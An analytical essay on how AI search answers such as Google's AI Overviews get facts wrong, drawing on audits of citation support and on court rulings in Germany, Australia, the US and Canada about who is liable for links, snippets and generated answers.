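The BBC's earlier study of the same four assistants separates the causes somewhat better. According to DW, the German broadcaster, almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors of their own, so those errors came from the writing rather than the BBC's articles. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem then fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Nobody seems to have repeated the international study in 2026, so its figures describe older models.

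### Medical answers

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, and 96.4% produced an Overview. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors list what a good answer to each question should include and avoid.

The public version of Oumi's support checker found support for 47.1% of the cited statements that it could check. The checker was stricter than the human reviewers, so the researchers adjusted the estimate to 56.7%, with a wide margin of error (45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

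According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, an older medical audit called SourceCheckup similarly found that working links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even in systems with retrieval.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score the Overviews against the doctors' lists. The Overviews received 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for omissions and 11% for incorrect statements. Neither a check on the sources nor an ordinary support score would catch most of these omissions.

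The model's writing may not be the only reason answers fail. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. Medical safeguards appeared in only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of featured snippets, which are excerpts that Google copies from web pages.

Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the citations supported an Overview and its accuracy score (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews with no citations also scored about as well as the rest. The model may have relied on what it learned in training, or Google may have added the citations after the model wrote the text, but the audit provides no way to tell which. The result is weaker evidence against support checks than it appears, because the scores mostly reflect omissions, which support does not measure, and because errors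 by the two automated judges would push any correlation towards zero.

Source quality predicted the combined accuracy and completeness scores only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.10 on one checklist for health websites and −0.05 on another. For medical questions, then, the strongest case is for having someone with medical knowledge judge the finished answer, because they could notice what is missing.

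### How good the sources are

The pages cited in the medical Overviews scored slightly lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six quality measures. Xu and colleagues found that the sites Overviews cite are more credible than those on the first page of results, but slightly less credible than the top three ordinary results (0.736 against 0.753). Someone who reads only the first few results probably gains nothing in source quality from an Overview.

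Other assistants also cite a mix of credible and doubtful pages. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports one audit in which 71.4% to 86.3% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. According to the survey, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested 19,154 cited pages and found signs of AI writing in about 16% of them. These figures are weak evidence of how many answers are wrong, because an AI-written page can be accurate, a detector can mistake human writing for AI writing, and an article from a credible newspaper can be out of date.

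### Whether readers check

Unsupported claims would matter less if readers opened the links, but most don't seem to. After the Munich judgment, Google repeated its argument that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder. But Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, and people may overstate such habits. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Clicking a search result is not quite the same as checking a citation, but both take the reader to the original page.

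Citations can reassure people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers to their questions, with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad links, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check.

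The EBU cites a BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. An operator therefore cannot rely on readers to check answers against their sources. Readers who do check may open a correct page and find that it doesn't contain the claim.

### Wrong answers and harmful ones

An Overview that gets a museum's opening year wrong does little harm. No audit has yet measured what share of harmful answers comes from bad documents, from the writing, or from combining sound documents.

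The medical audit comes closest to measuring harm. For 2,065 questions, doctors had named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews made at least one of them. That is about 458 Overviews, or 13% of all those the researchers scored. But the figure includes claims that are merely inaccurate, and the researchers did not trace the claims to their causes. The figure also depends on checking for specific claims, since 28% of the Overviews that had passed a general check for factual errors still made one of the claims the doctors had warned against.

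The most common cause of error isn't necessarily the most common cause of harm. Suppose 1,000 answers include 90 wrong ones, 30 from bad sources and 60 from bad writing. If a third of the source errors are harmful but only one in twenty of the writing errors is, bad sources produce ten harmful answers and bad writing produces three. An operator who counted only errors would fix the writing first, even though bad sources caused more of the harmful answers. The operator would also miss harmful answers that are true, such as one that tells a violent man where his former partner now lives.

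To measure properly how often the source or the writing is at fault, an auditor would have to find the harmful answers first and then compare each one with the passages the model received. Outside researchers usually see only the links. Google has the passages behind its Overviews, and a hospital could save the passages its own assistant uses, then ask a doctor to compare a few hundred answers with them.

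## How courts have treated links, snippets and search suggestions

An auditor who finds a false answer can leave open whether the source or the writing was at fault, but a court has to decide who is responsible. Judges faced that problem long before search engines wrote summaries, because people sued over links, snippets, map points generated from addresses, and search suggestions. The judges generally considered whose words had done the harm, who had selected or combined them, and whether the search engine could have checked them, but the weight they gave each point varied widely between countries.

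### Links to other people's pages

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), gave search engines broad protection in 2018. The plaintiffs had found web pages that insulted them over their alleged role in an internet forum. They wanted Google to stop linking to the pages, filter out similar ones, identify the authors and pay compensation, but the court rejected every claim.

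In *IPRspr 2018-274* (2018), the BGH reasoned that other people had written the insults, and that Google had not adopted them as its own by indexing the pages automatically. An operator adopts someone else's content only if a reasonable user would think it had taken responsibility for the content, and courts should be slow to reach that conclusion.

A search engine still has some duties, but fewer than a company that hosts a blog. The host can ask the blogger to respond to a complaint. A search engine usually has no dealings with whoever wrote the pages it finds, so it can't easily learn who is right. If it risked liability for every wrong decision, it might remove any page that attracted a complaint, including lawful pages. Removing a link also hides the whole page, even if only one sentence is unlawful. The BGH also reasoned that people could not make sensible use of the internet without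 search engines, and that a general duty to check pages could threaten the whole search business. The Munich court that later ruled against Google quotes this passage at length (LG München I, 2026).

A search engine therefore has to act only when someone gives it specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The BGH's examples include child pornography, calls for violence, a final judgment against the author, and obvious cases of mistaken identity. The insults in this case were harsh, but they related to a real dispute, so they were not obviously unlawful.

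The main weakness of this rule is that many damaging falsehoods look ordinary. If a web page falsely reports that a small turf supplier paid a fine, nobody at Google can see at first glance that the report is wrong. The supplier can sue the author only if it can identify them.

The rule may also protect Google less against individuals than against companies. In 2022 the BGH set aside an appeal judgment that had found no obvious violation in Google's link to an accurate report of a crime more than 30 years old (case reproduced by the legal research service Omnilex, 2022). The claim against Google rested on European data-protection law, which companies cannot use.

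Australian law starts from a much wider idea of responsibility. Under *Webb v Bloch*, a 1928 decision of the High Court of Australia, anyone who takes part in communicating a defamatory statement can count as its publisher, whether or not they know what it says. In *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022), the High Court had to decide whether providing a link amounts to taking part.

George Defteros is a Melbourne solicitor who represented people involved in the city's gangland wars. In 2004 he was charged with conspiracy to murder, but prosecutors withdrew the charge the following year. In 2016 he learned that a search for his name still produced a link to a 2004 newspaper article headed "Underworld loses valued friend at court".

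The trial judge held Google responsible for the article and awarded him $40,000. She thought a search result was closer to a librarian who fetches a book and hands it over bookmarked at the right page than to an entry in a library catalogue. The appeal court agreed, but the High Court reversed the decision by five votes to two, as the law firm Mallesons' *Only the link* explains. According to Chambers' *High Court rules Google is not a publisher in defamation case*, Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gleeson wrote that the link "merely facilitated access" to the article.

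The trial judge's librarian analogy is still the best argument against that result. The user typed a name, and Google picked this article out of trillions of pages. If any act of participation is enough, it is hard to see why this one was not. The majority's position makes more sense if helping a reader reach a statement is different from making it. The trial judge had also found that Google's search engine could not evaluate what the words on a page meant or whether they were true or defamatory.

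### When the snippet carries the accusation

The snippet in the Defteros case called Defteros a "Pub bouncer-turned-criminal lawyer" but did not repeat the article's damaging suggestion that he had become a friend of criminals. The High Court therefore ruled on a link with harmless text around it. A snippet can also contain the accusation itself, so a reader learns of it without opening the page.

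Janice Duffy sued Google in South Australia over search results that repeated accusations from a complaints website. She won, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the finding against Google in *Google Inc v Duffy* (2017). The judges also considered Google's responsibility for the linked pages. According to the High Court of Australia's summary of their reasons, Justice Hinton regarded a search result as an "enticement" to click, while Chief Justice Kourakis thought a result could incorporate the content of the page behind it. The appeal court in the Defteros case applied both ideas to a result that repeated none of the damaging text.

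Enticement is a problematic test because every search result is meant to make people want to click. Applied broadly, it would make a search engine responsible for almost any page it finds. The High Court did not accept that Google had published the article about Defteros, but it left some room for claims like Duffy's. Sookman (2022) notes in *Google's defamation liability* that a search engine may still be liable if a result encourages people to click, or if it endorses the linked content in context. The decision also does not clearly protect a snippet that is itself defamatory.

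An operator could respond by showing less text, but that would not always help the person the article is about. A snippet saying that the charge had been withdrawn would have been fairer to Defteros than a link alone.

### Section 230 and the missing "not"

American law on this subject grew out of a dispute over message boards. In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's libellous message, reasoning that Prodigy acted like a newspaper because it deleted some offensive messages. Prodigy received more than 60,000 messages a day and could not read them all. Under the ruling, a service that made an honest effort to remove the worst messages risked liability that it could have avoided by removing nothing.

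Congress overturned this result in 1996 with Section 230. An online service does not count as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. It loses this protection if it is even partly responsible for the "creation or development" of the information.

A federal appeals court in California narrowed the meaning of "developing" a text, which could otherwise cover almost anything a website does with it. The case concerned Roommates.com, a site for people offering or seeking spare rooms. The site made subscribers state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and choose from menus what they would accept in a housemate. It used the answers to decide which rooms each person heard about. A gay man, for instance, was not told about rooms whose owners had excluded gay men. Two fair-housing groups sued the site for discrimination.

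In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), Chief Judge Kozinski wrote that a website develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Roommates.com could not use Section 230 to defend its compulsory questions, the profiles it built from the answers, or its filtering. It kept that protection for an open-ended comment box. Some subscribers used the box to ask for white housemates, but the site had not prompted them to and published their comments unchanged.

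Kozinski illustrated the test with an editor who receives a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork". The editor may correct the spelling or shorten the message without losing protection, but an editor who deletes the word "not" has turned an innocent message into a libel and is responsible for it. Every remaining word comes from the original author, so the test can cover harm caused solely by an omission.

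Three judges dissented on the profiles and the filtering. Judge McKeown, writing for them, objected that the majority had confused whether the site broke the law with whether it could be sued at all. This is the strongest criticism of the test, because Section 230 is supposed to end weak cases early, before a website has spent much on lawyers, but a judge can't decide whether a site contributed to something unlawful without first considering what was unlawful about it. Kozinski replied that courts should decide close cases in the website's favour.

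The test's limits are still uncertain. In 2025 another appeals court allowed a case against EZ Lynk, which distributes software for cars, to proceed because the company had allegedly worked with the makers of programs that defeat pollution controls. The law professor Eric Goldman objects in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that all app stores work with developers to make sure their products run properly.

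### O'Kroley's snippet

When Colin O'Kroley searched for his name on Google, a snippet appeared to connect him to a child-indecency case. It showed the words "indecency with a child", an ellipsis, and then the name of his lawsuit, which happened to come next in a digest of Texas court rulings. O'Kroley complained, but Google left the result up, and he sued for $19.2 trillion.

Judge Sutton (2016), in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, held that Section 230 protected Google. The company had removed some spaces and changed the font, which was ordinary editing. The ellipsis that made the text damaging, by joining the two cases, was already in the digest's own preview, so Google had not added it. The complaint made no difference, because deciding whether to withdraw a text is also part of a publisher's ordinary work.

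Goldman (2016), in *Search Engine Snippets Protected By Section 230*, points out that the ellipsis let the court avoid a harder question. Google's software had still assembled the snippet, and if readers took its two halves as a single statement, Google had arguably created a new meaning from someone else's words, much as an editor does by deleting "not". O'Kroley offered no evidence about how people read the snippet.

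Goldman also considers a reasonable defence of the ruling. Experienced users may know that a snippet is only a fragment, and the link lets them see the rest. Anyone who opened the digest would have found that the cases were unrelated. But this defence depends on how people behave, and the court had no evidence about that either. American courts continue to protect ordinary search results. In October 2025 an Illinois court rejected a man's claim over articles that appeared when people searched for him.

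### From an address to a point on a map

A lawsuit by fourteen locksmith companies tested how much a search engine could change other people's words before they became its own. The companies alleged that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had filled their results with dishonest locksmiths who pretended to be local. Someone who is locked out usually wants the nearest locksmith, so a false location could bring in a lot of business.

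Some of the dishonest firms gave false street addresses, which the search engines showed as points on a map. Others gave only a region and an area code. If a firm claimed to serve the Washington area, the search engines allegedly marked an arbitrary spot there.

In *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC*, Chief Judge Garland (2019) found that Section 230 covered map points based on either exact addresses or vaguer locations. Showing an address on a map only presents the same information in another form. The vaguer locations also came from the locksmiths, since the point had to fall within the area they had named, and the software treated honest and dishonest firms alike. It didn't matter whether the search engines knew that the firms were lying, because under American law, telling a service that someone else's content is false does not make the service responsible for it.

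The part about vague locations is hard to defend. A firm may claim only to serve Washington, but the map places it on a particular street. A support checker would mark that location as unsupported. Goldman (2019), in *D.C. Circuit Issues Sweeping Pro-Section 230 Opinion*, calls this "faux precision", but notes that the court protected it because a site that shows all its results on a map has to put each firm somewhere. The map could shade the whole area instead.

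The software's neutrality also doesn't show whose information the point contains. A program that adds a false detail to every listing treats all the firms equally, but it is still the source of that detail.

Garland did set limits on how far Section 230 protects what a service derives from other people's information. At the hearing, the search engines' lawyers suggested that their clients would be immune even if they invented addresses. The court called this "remarkable" and rejected it, because nobody else would have provided an invented address. That limit matters for unsupported claims in AI-written text.

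### Search suggestions

In 2013, the BGH had considered a less obvious form of authorship, search suggestions. R.S., the founder of a company selling food supplements and cosmetics, found that when he typed his name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). He said that he had no connection with either and that no search result linked him to them.

The lower court thought that the suggestions meant only that other people had searched for those words together, or that the words appeared together on some page. Since that was true, it thought R.S. had to put up with them. The BGH disagreed in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). It reasoned that Google designs its suggestions to be useful, so people expect them to relate to the name they typed, and a reader could conclude that R.S. really was connected to fraud. Google's program had made that connection from its users' searches,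 so the court treated the suggestion as Google's own content. The legal protection for services that store other people's content therefore did not apply.

Even so, the court did not hold Google liable for every false suggestion. It reasoned that writing the software was lawful and that a damaging combination could arise only from what users typed, so Google could be faulted at most for failing to take adequate precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. A filter might work for child pornography, but not for every possible false statement about every person. Google therefore had to act only once it knew about a violation, and then had to prevent similar ones. The BGH sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether Google had done enough.

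This compromise seems awkward because, if the suggestion was Google's own, Google gets the same grace period as the host of a stranger's blog. A newspaper that printed "R.S. fraud" could not excuse itself by saying that nobody had complained yet. The best defense of the compromise is that a newspaper's editors choose each headline, while autocomplete produces new suggestions with every letter a person types, and Google can't tell from the search data whether R.S. defrauded anyone.

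Under German law, Google has a stricter duty for the search suggestions it generates than for its links to other people's pages. Once someone complains, Google must act on any unlawful suggestion, but must act on a link only if that link leads to an obvious violation.

### One mistake under different rules

| Ruling | Whose words | Who selected or combined them | Could the operator check? | When it must act |
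|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGH, links (2018) | Other people's | Google's index and ranking | Rarely, without contact with the authors | After notice of an obvious violation |
| BGH, suggestions (2013) | Google's own | Google's program, from users' searches | Not all in advance, but after a complaint | After notice of any violation |
| *O'Kroley* (2016) | A legal digest's | Google's software, from a preview that already had the gap | Made no difference | Never |
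| *Marshall's Locksmith* (2019) | The locksmiths' | Software that treated all firms alike | Made no difference | Never |
| *Defteros* (2022) | A newspaper's | Google's ranking, in response to a search | Did not decide the case | Never, if the text around the link is harmless |

Suppose a Google search for Tom Reed, a prize-winning gardener, produces a snippet that links his name to a fine another Tom Reed paid for dumping waste. The gardener complains to Google, which does nothing. In Germany he would have a good case if his complaint made the confusion obvious. In Australia he could argue that the snippet itself made the accusation, as in Duffy's case. In the United States he would probably lose, however clear the mistake, unless he could persuade a court that Google's software had created the false connection.

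Under all of these rules, the injured person has to discover the problem. R.S. happened to type his own name, but Ashley MacIsaac learned what was in Google's AI Overview about him only after he had lost a concert because of it. Waiting for a complaint is easier to justify when an operator has no practical way to check the words beforehand. In May 2026 LG München I refused to extend either German precedent to AI Overviews.

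## How courts have treated generated answers

The Munich case began with a Google autocomplete suggestion that added "Betrugsmasche", a German word for a scam, to the name of a local publisher's online shop. According to the publisher, this search produced an AI Overview on January 20, 2026 that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices.

The publisher and one of its subsidiaries asked Munich's Regional Court I for an interim injunction, a fast order made without a full trial. In its judgment of May 28, 2026 (LG München I), the court banned Google from repeating most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court awarded no compensation because the case was only about stopping the accusations. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*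 (2026), so a higher court may still reject the reasoning. PPC Land thinks the judges wrote that reasoning with an appeal in mind.

### How the accusations arose

The judgment in LG München I (2026) reproduces the Overviews. The first reads like advice from a consumer group. It lists the signs of the alleged scam and advises readers to refuse unjustified demands, object in writing and consult a lawyer. It also links the publishers to two companies that it associates with subscription traps. A second Overview, dated six days later, describes unexpected bills for "premium gold packages" after phone calls that many people could not remember.

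Both Overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about another business and did not mention the publishers. A sworn statement denied any connection with the two companies, and Google produced no evidence of one. One of the companies had a name similar to the shop's, so the error was probably a conflation like the one that led to the cancellation of an Ashley MacIsaac concert.

The publishers complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced much the same accusations, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

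### Google's defence

Google argued that it was only running a search engine, which automatically displays what other people have written. If so, under the Federal Court of Justice's 2018 ruling on links, it would have to act only after notice of an obvious violation. Google said this violation was not obvious because it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies.

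Google also argued that many of the accusations had a basis. On review sites and forums, customers had complained about subscriptions they had paid for and not received, unjustified payment reminders and poor service. Users could follow the links to check the Overview, and Google's lawyers said that people know not to trust AI-generated information blindly.

### Why the court treated the Overview as Google's own statement

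The first of the court's two main reasons was that the Overview presented the search results in its own words and order. It answered the query with a "Yes", grouped the accusations under headings and added advice, and none of the linked pages had this structure. The court held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms.

The court gave more weight to the second reason, that the Overview made claims found on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other companies or described frequent name changes between them.

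The first reason covers far more answers than the second. Almost every AI Overview uses its own words and structure, but most don't invent a link between a business and a fraud. Google is responsible for the content of nearly every Overview if the first reason is enough by itself, but only for Overviews that go beyond their sources if the second is also necessary. Both reasons applied in this case, so the judgment does not settle whether the first is enough.

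The court did not accept the argument that readers could check the links. German press law holds newspapers responsible for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The court applied the same rule to the Overview, which was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to doubt it. The judges added that Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

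### Why the older precedents did not apply

The 2018 ruling protected search engines partly because people need them in order to use the internet. The Munich court said people do not need Overviews, since the ordinary links already let them navigate the web.

The 2018 ruling also assumed that a search engine could not easily investigate pages written by strangers. The Munich court pointed out that Google could check its own statements without contacting anyone, at least by comparing them with the pages they were based on. It left open whether Google had to do this before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, a limit the 2018 ruling had set for links.

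The court also worried that nobody would be responsible for an invented accusation. The publishers could not sue the law firm, because its article had not accused them of anything. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, the publishers would have no remedy against a false statement that took some investigation to disprove.

This is the best argument in the judgment, but it applies only to claims that no source makes. If an Overview accurately repeats a false accusation from a blog, the injured person can at least try to sue the blogger. That may be difficult when the blogger is anonymous, but the same is true with ordinary search results.

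### Which claims the court banned

The court considered the accusations one by one, and the publishers lost on two of them.

| Accusation | What the court found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The publishers have ties to the two companies | No linked page made the connection, and the sworn statement denied it | Banned |
| The main publisher sends bills after phone calls that never took place | The claim came from the law firm's article about another business | Banned |
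| They lure customers into subscription traps | Customer reviews complained about service, not about subscribing unknowingly | Banned |
| They do not unlock paid digital content and cannot be reached by phone | Some reviews may have said so, but Google did not show that it was true | Banned |
| They work with a debt collection agency | The publishers did not show that it was false | Not banned |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | Neither Overview contained this statement | Not banned |

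A support checker could have passed the claims about digital content and the telephone if reviewers really had made these complaints. The court banned the claims anyway. Under German law, someone who makes a factual claim that damages a reputation normally has to show that it is true, and the court did not accept reviews by unknown users as proof. An accurate summary of the reviews could therefore still be unlawful.

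The debt collection claim shows that the opposite can happen too. The court did not consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it true, so the publishers had to prove it false, and their sworn statement did not mention it. A court could let an invented claim stand in the same way if it did little damage and the injured company had no proof that it was false.

The last finding is puzzling because the first Overview ended by describing "a known scam" that sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. Perhaps the judges thought these words described the scam and not the publishers, but they did not say so.

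The court treated the general accusation of dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but the judges gave this one little weight because it rested on the false connection with the other companies. They also reasoned that an algorithm had produced it and that it did not express anyone's convictions.

### Perfume imitations in Berlin

Four days later, another German court reached a result much more favourable to Google. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to answers about "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known brands. When someone asked for imitations of a named perfume, AI Overviews and AI Mode listed sellers and linked to their websites. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks to advertise the imitations.

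Under EU law, a business uses a trademark only if it has some control over the use and the mark forms part of its own commercial communication. The Berlin court found that Google's answers did not meet this test. It inferred from the many links, snippets and preview images that a reasonably attentive user would see an Overview as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write content of its own. It also found that Google had no decisive influence on the answers' content, because that depended on what other people had published.

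The court went further and stated that Google does not influence which sources its answers draw on. This is hard to accept because Google designs the ranking and has restricted certain sources, such as satire. The court may have meant only that Google did not favour its advertisers, since the court noted that the perfume company had offered no evidence of such favouritism.

The company also lost its claim for unfair competition, because Google doesn't sell perfume and received no payment for the links in the answers.

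### Surgery in Frankfurt

In an earlier case, which a Frankfurt court decided on September 10, 2025, a group of doctors complained about an Overview on penis enlargement. The Overview stated that surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body and move it outwards, when they actually loosen the ligaments that hold it in place. The doctors argued that the mistake would frighten patients away, and relied on a German law that prevents dominant companies from unreasonably obstructing other businesses.

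The surgeons lost because the court read the Overview as a whole. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* reports that the bullet points after the disputed sentence described the operation correctly. A checker that scored each claim separately would probably have flagged the sentence, but the judges thought an ordinary reader would understand it from the rest of the text.

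The court accepted that a false Overview could in principle break competition law, especially on a medical subject. Accounts differ on whether the court treated the Overview's text as Google's own. According to heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the judges left this open. PPC Land reports that they rejected the argument that an Overview is merely third-party information. Both could be partly right, since judges can express doubts about an argument without ruling on it.

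### Whether the German rulings conflict

Lawyers disagree about how well these rulings fit together. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the Munich and Berlin rulings do not necessarily contradict each other. In its interpretation, both courts asked whether the answer still looked like a search result or had become an independent statement. The Munich Overview added accusations and advice, while the Berlin answers stayed close to the search results and included a link for every statement.

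The Berlin judgment does not really contain this rule, which would be convenient for operators because a support check could show how it applied to an answer. The court mentioned "numerous links" but did not find that every statement matched one. It added that users would understand the answers the same way even if the text did not expressly refer to its sources.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from another law firm, describes "markedly different views" of what a search engine does. This seems closer to the truth. The rulings are compatible, because using a trademark and injuring a reputation are different legal questions, but the courts' reasons are harder to reconcile. The Munich court thought Google controlled what its AI produced and that readers would take the answer at face value. The Berlin court thought Google did not control the content and that readers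 would recognise it as a summary of other people's pages.

The conflict would matter if an Overview accurately summarised a page that falsely accused someone of fraud. The Berlin reasoning suggests that the accusation would still be attributed to the page's author. In Munich, Google might be responsible because the Overview used its own words, and Google would have to show that the accusation was true.

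Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, thinks that German courts are converging on holding operators responsible. Besides Munich and Frankfurt, he cites a September 2025 Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's invented claim and a May 2026 ruling by the higher regional court in Hamm, based on unfair-competition law. He leaves out Berlin, which weakens the case for convergence. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could clarify the law.

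### AI-written advertisements in the United States

American courts have to decide whether Section 230 protects text that a company's AI writes. On March 24, 2026, a California judge issued rulings in two lawsuits against Meta, and they suggest where the protection might end. Both cases concerned Facebook and Instagram advertisements for a fraud in which criminals persuade people to buy cheap shares, then sell their own at the inflated price.

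In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that Meta's AI had helped write the advertisements. Advertisers can use Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool to generate new versions of their text and images. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, on Tushnet's blog, describes a test in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about earning 10% a week. The tool produced that offer and added lines that weren't in the request, including a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system".

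Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from this part of the case. If the allegations were true, Meta met the test from the Roommates.com case because it had contributed materially to what made the advertisements unlawful. The scammers had supplied the idea, but he wrote that the added language "is still the creation of Meta".

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent advertisements to more people. Judge Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230 because only the scammers had chosen to lie.

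Together the rulings distinguish selecting what people see from writing it. In a retrieval-augmented system, fetching a page resembles the selection in *Suddeth*, and writing an answer resembles generating the AI text in *Bouck*. A court that followed both might protect Google's choice of pages but not a false sentence that its model added.

It would still be unclear whether Section 230 protects paraphrases. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 covers text a model copies word for word but not new text it produces. Nearly every sentence in an AI Overview would then lose protection. But a model that accurately rewords a false accusation hasn't made it any more false, so it may not have contributed materially to the illegality. On this narrower reading of *Bouck*, Section 230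 would protect many claims that the sources support and leave operators responsible for invented ones.

*Bouck* does not settle the question because Judge Seeborg dismissed it on other grounds on June 11. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta itself made false statements that led them to buy shares. That made it a securities fraud case, which a 1998 federal law barred them from bringing under state law. In July another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason, and no court found Meta liable for what its AI had written.

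### A chatbot's accusations against an activist

*Starbuck v. Google* is closer to the Munich case because it concerns reputational harm. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbot Bard, a predecessor of Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case.

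According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Adams recognised that AI had opened "a new frontier for defamation law", but thought ordinary defamation rules were enough at this early stage. The ruling only allows Starbuck to try to prove his claims. It does not establish who is legally the author of a chatbot's answer.

Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased the model against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams let the theory stay in the case because, without any evidence yet from Google, she could not rule out that an AI tool can examine its own programming. A chatbot's account of how its developers built it is weak evidence, because the chatbot can generate a false account as easily as a false accusation. Google's internal records would be much better evidence.

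Wolf River Electric's lawsuit in Minnesota could provide a more direct ruling on AI Overviews.

### An airline's chatbot and its own website

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a wrong answer that linked to the correct information. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares for bereaved passengers after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the linked page on Air Canada's website said that passengers could not claim it after they had travelled.

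Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's answers accurate. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another.

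The Air Canada case was easier than the Munich case because Air Canada had published both the page and the chatbot's answer, so it could not blame a third party for either. The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether the chatbot used retrieval, but comparing its answer with the linked page would have revealed the contradiction.

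### Objections to making operators liable

Grünecker's commentary makes a reasonable case for the Berlin approach. Search engines have always used software to choose, order and shorten other people's text, so it is not obvious why writing a summary in full sentences should make them the author. If operators are liable for every generated answer, they may also withhold useful ones.

The danger is greatest with warnings. Suppose someone receives a suspicious bill and searches for the company's name to check whether it is a scam. An Overview that accurately summarised dozens of complaints could save that person money. But under the Munich rule, Google might have to prove that the complaints were true, which would be difficult if their authors were anonymous. Google's safest course would be to show no Overview, even when the company was dishonest.

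The Munich court would presumably answer that the complaints would still appear in the ordinary results. This limits the loss, although a worried person would have to read more. Google could also attribute the complaints to the people who made them. The court objected that Google had turned reviews into its own claims, so "three reviewers report that they could not cancel" might be less risky than "customers cannot cancel". No court has approved this solution, and an attributed accusation can still damage a reputation.

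Grünecker also points to an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat AI developers as the authors of everything their models produce. This is weak support because the code is not binding, and transparency rules do not necessarily determine who is liable for a false accusation.

Vetrugno argues that a company that puts a generative system between itself and the public should be responsible for what the system produces. This is persuasive for claims the system invents, because only the operator could have prevented them. It is less persuasive when the system accurately repeats a false accusation from a source, because the source's author also made the accusation and may be easier to hold to account.

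### Why liability does not settle where to check

The Munich injunction specifies what Google must not display, but not how to prevent it. Removing the law firm's warning as a source would not be a good solution, because nothing in the judgment suggests that the warning was wrong about the business it described, and people dealing with that business might need it.

Google could comply most directly by scanning finished answers for the banned accusations against these two publishers. Deleting the original Overviews would not be enough, because Google generates new ones for later searches, and these could repeat the accusations in different words. But a filter for two publishers would not protect other companies that Google confuses with fraudsters. Comparing answers with their sources would protect them better, since it could catch an invented connection before anyone complained.

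But the court mentioned comparison with the sources to show that Google could check its statements. It did not decide that an answer is lawful if it matches its sources, so an operator would also have to consider how reliable sources such as the customer reviews were.

When Google's duty to check an Overview begins also affects how it can check. If the duty begins only after a complaint, a person could read the answer and its sources. If Google is responsible from the moment the Overview appears, it needs software that can check answers in seconds, and that software will miss some errors and flag some correct answers. The Munich court did not have to choose between these rules.

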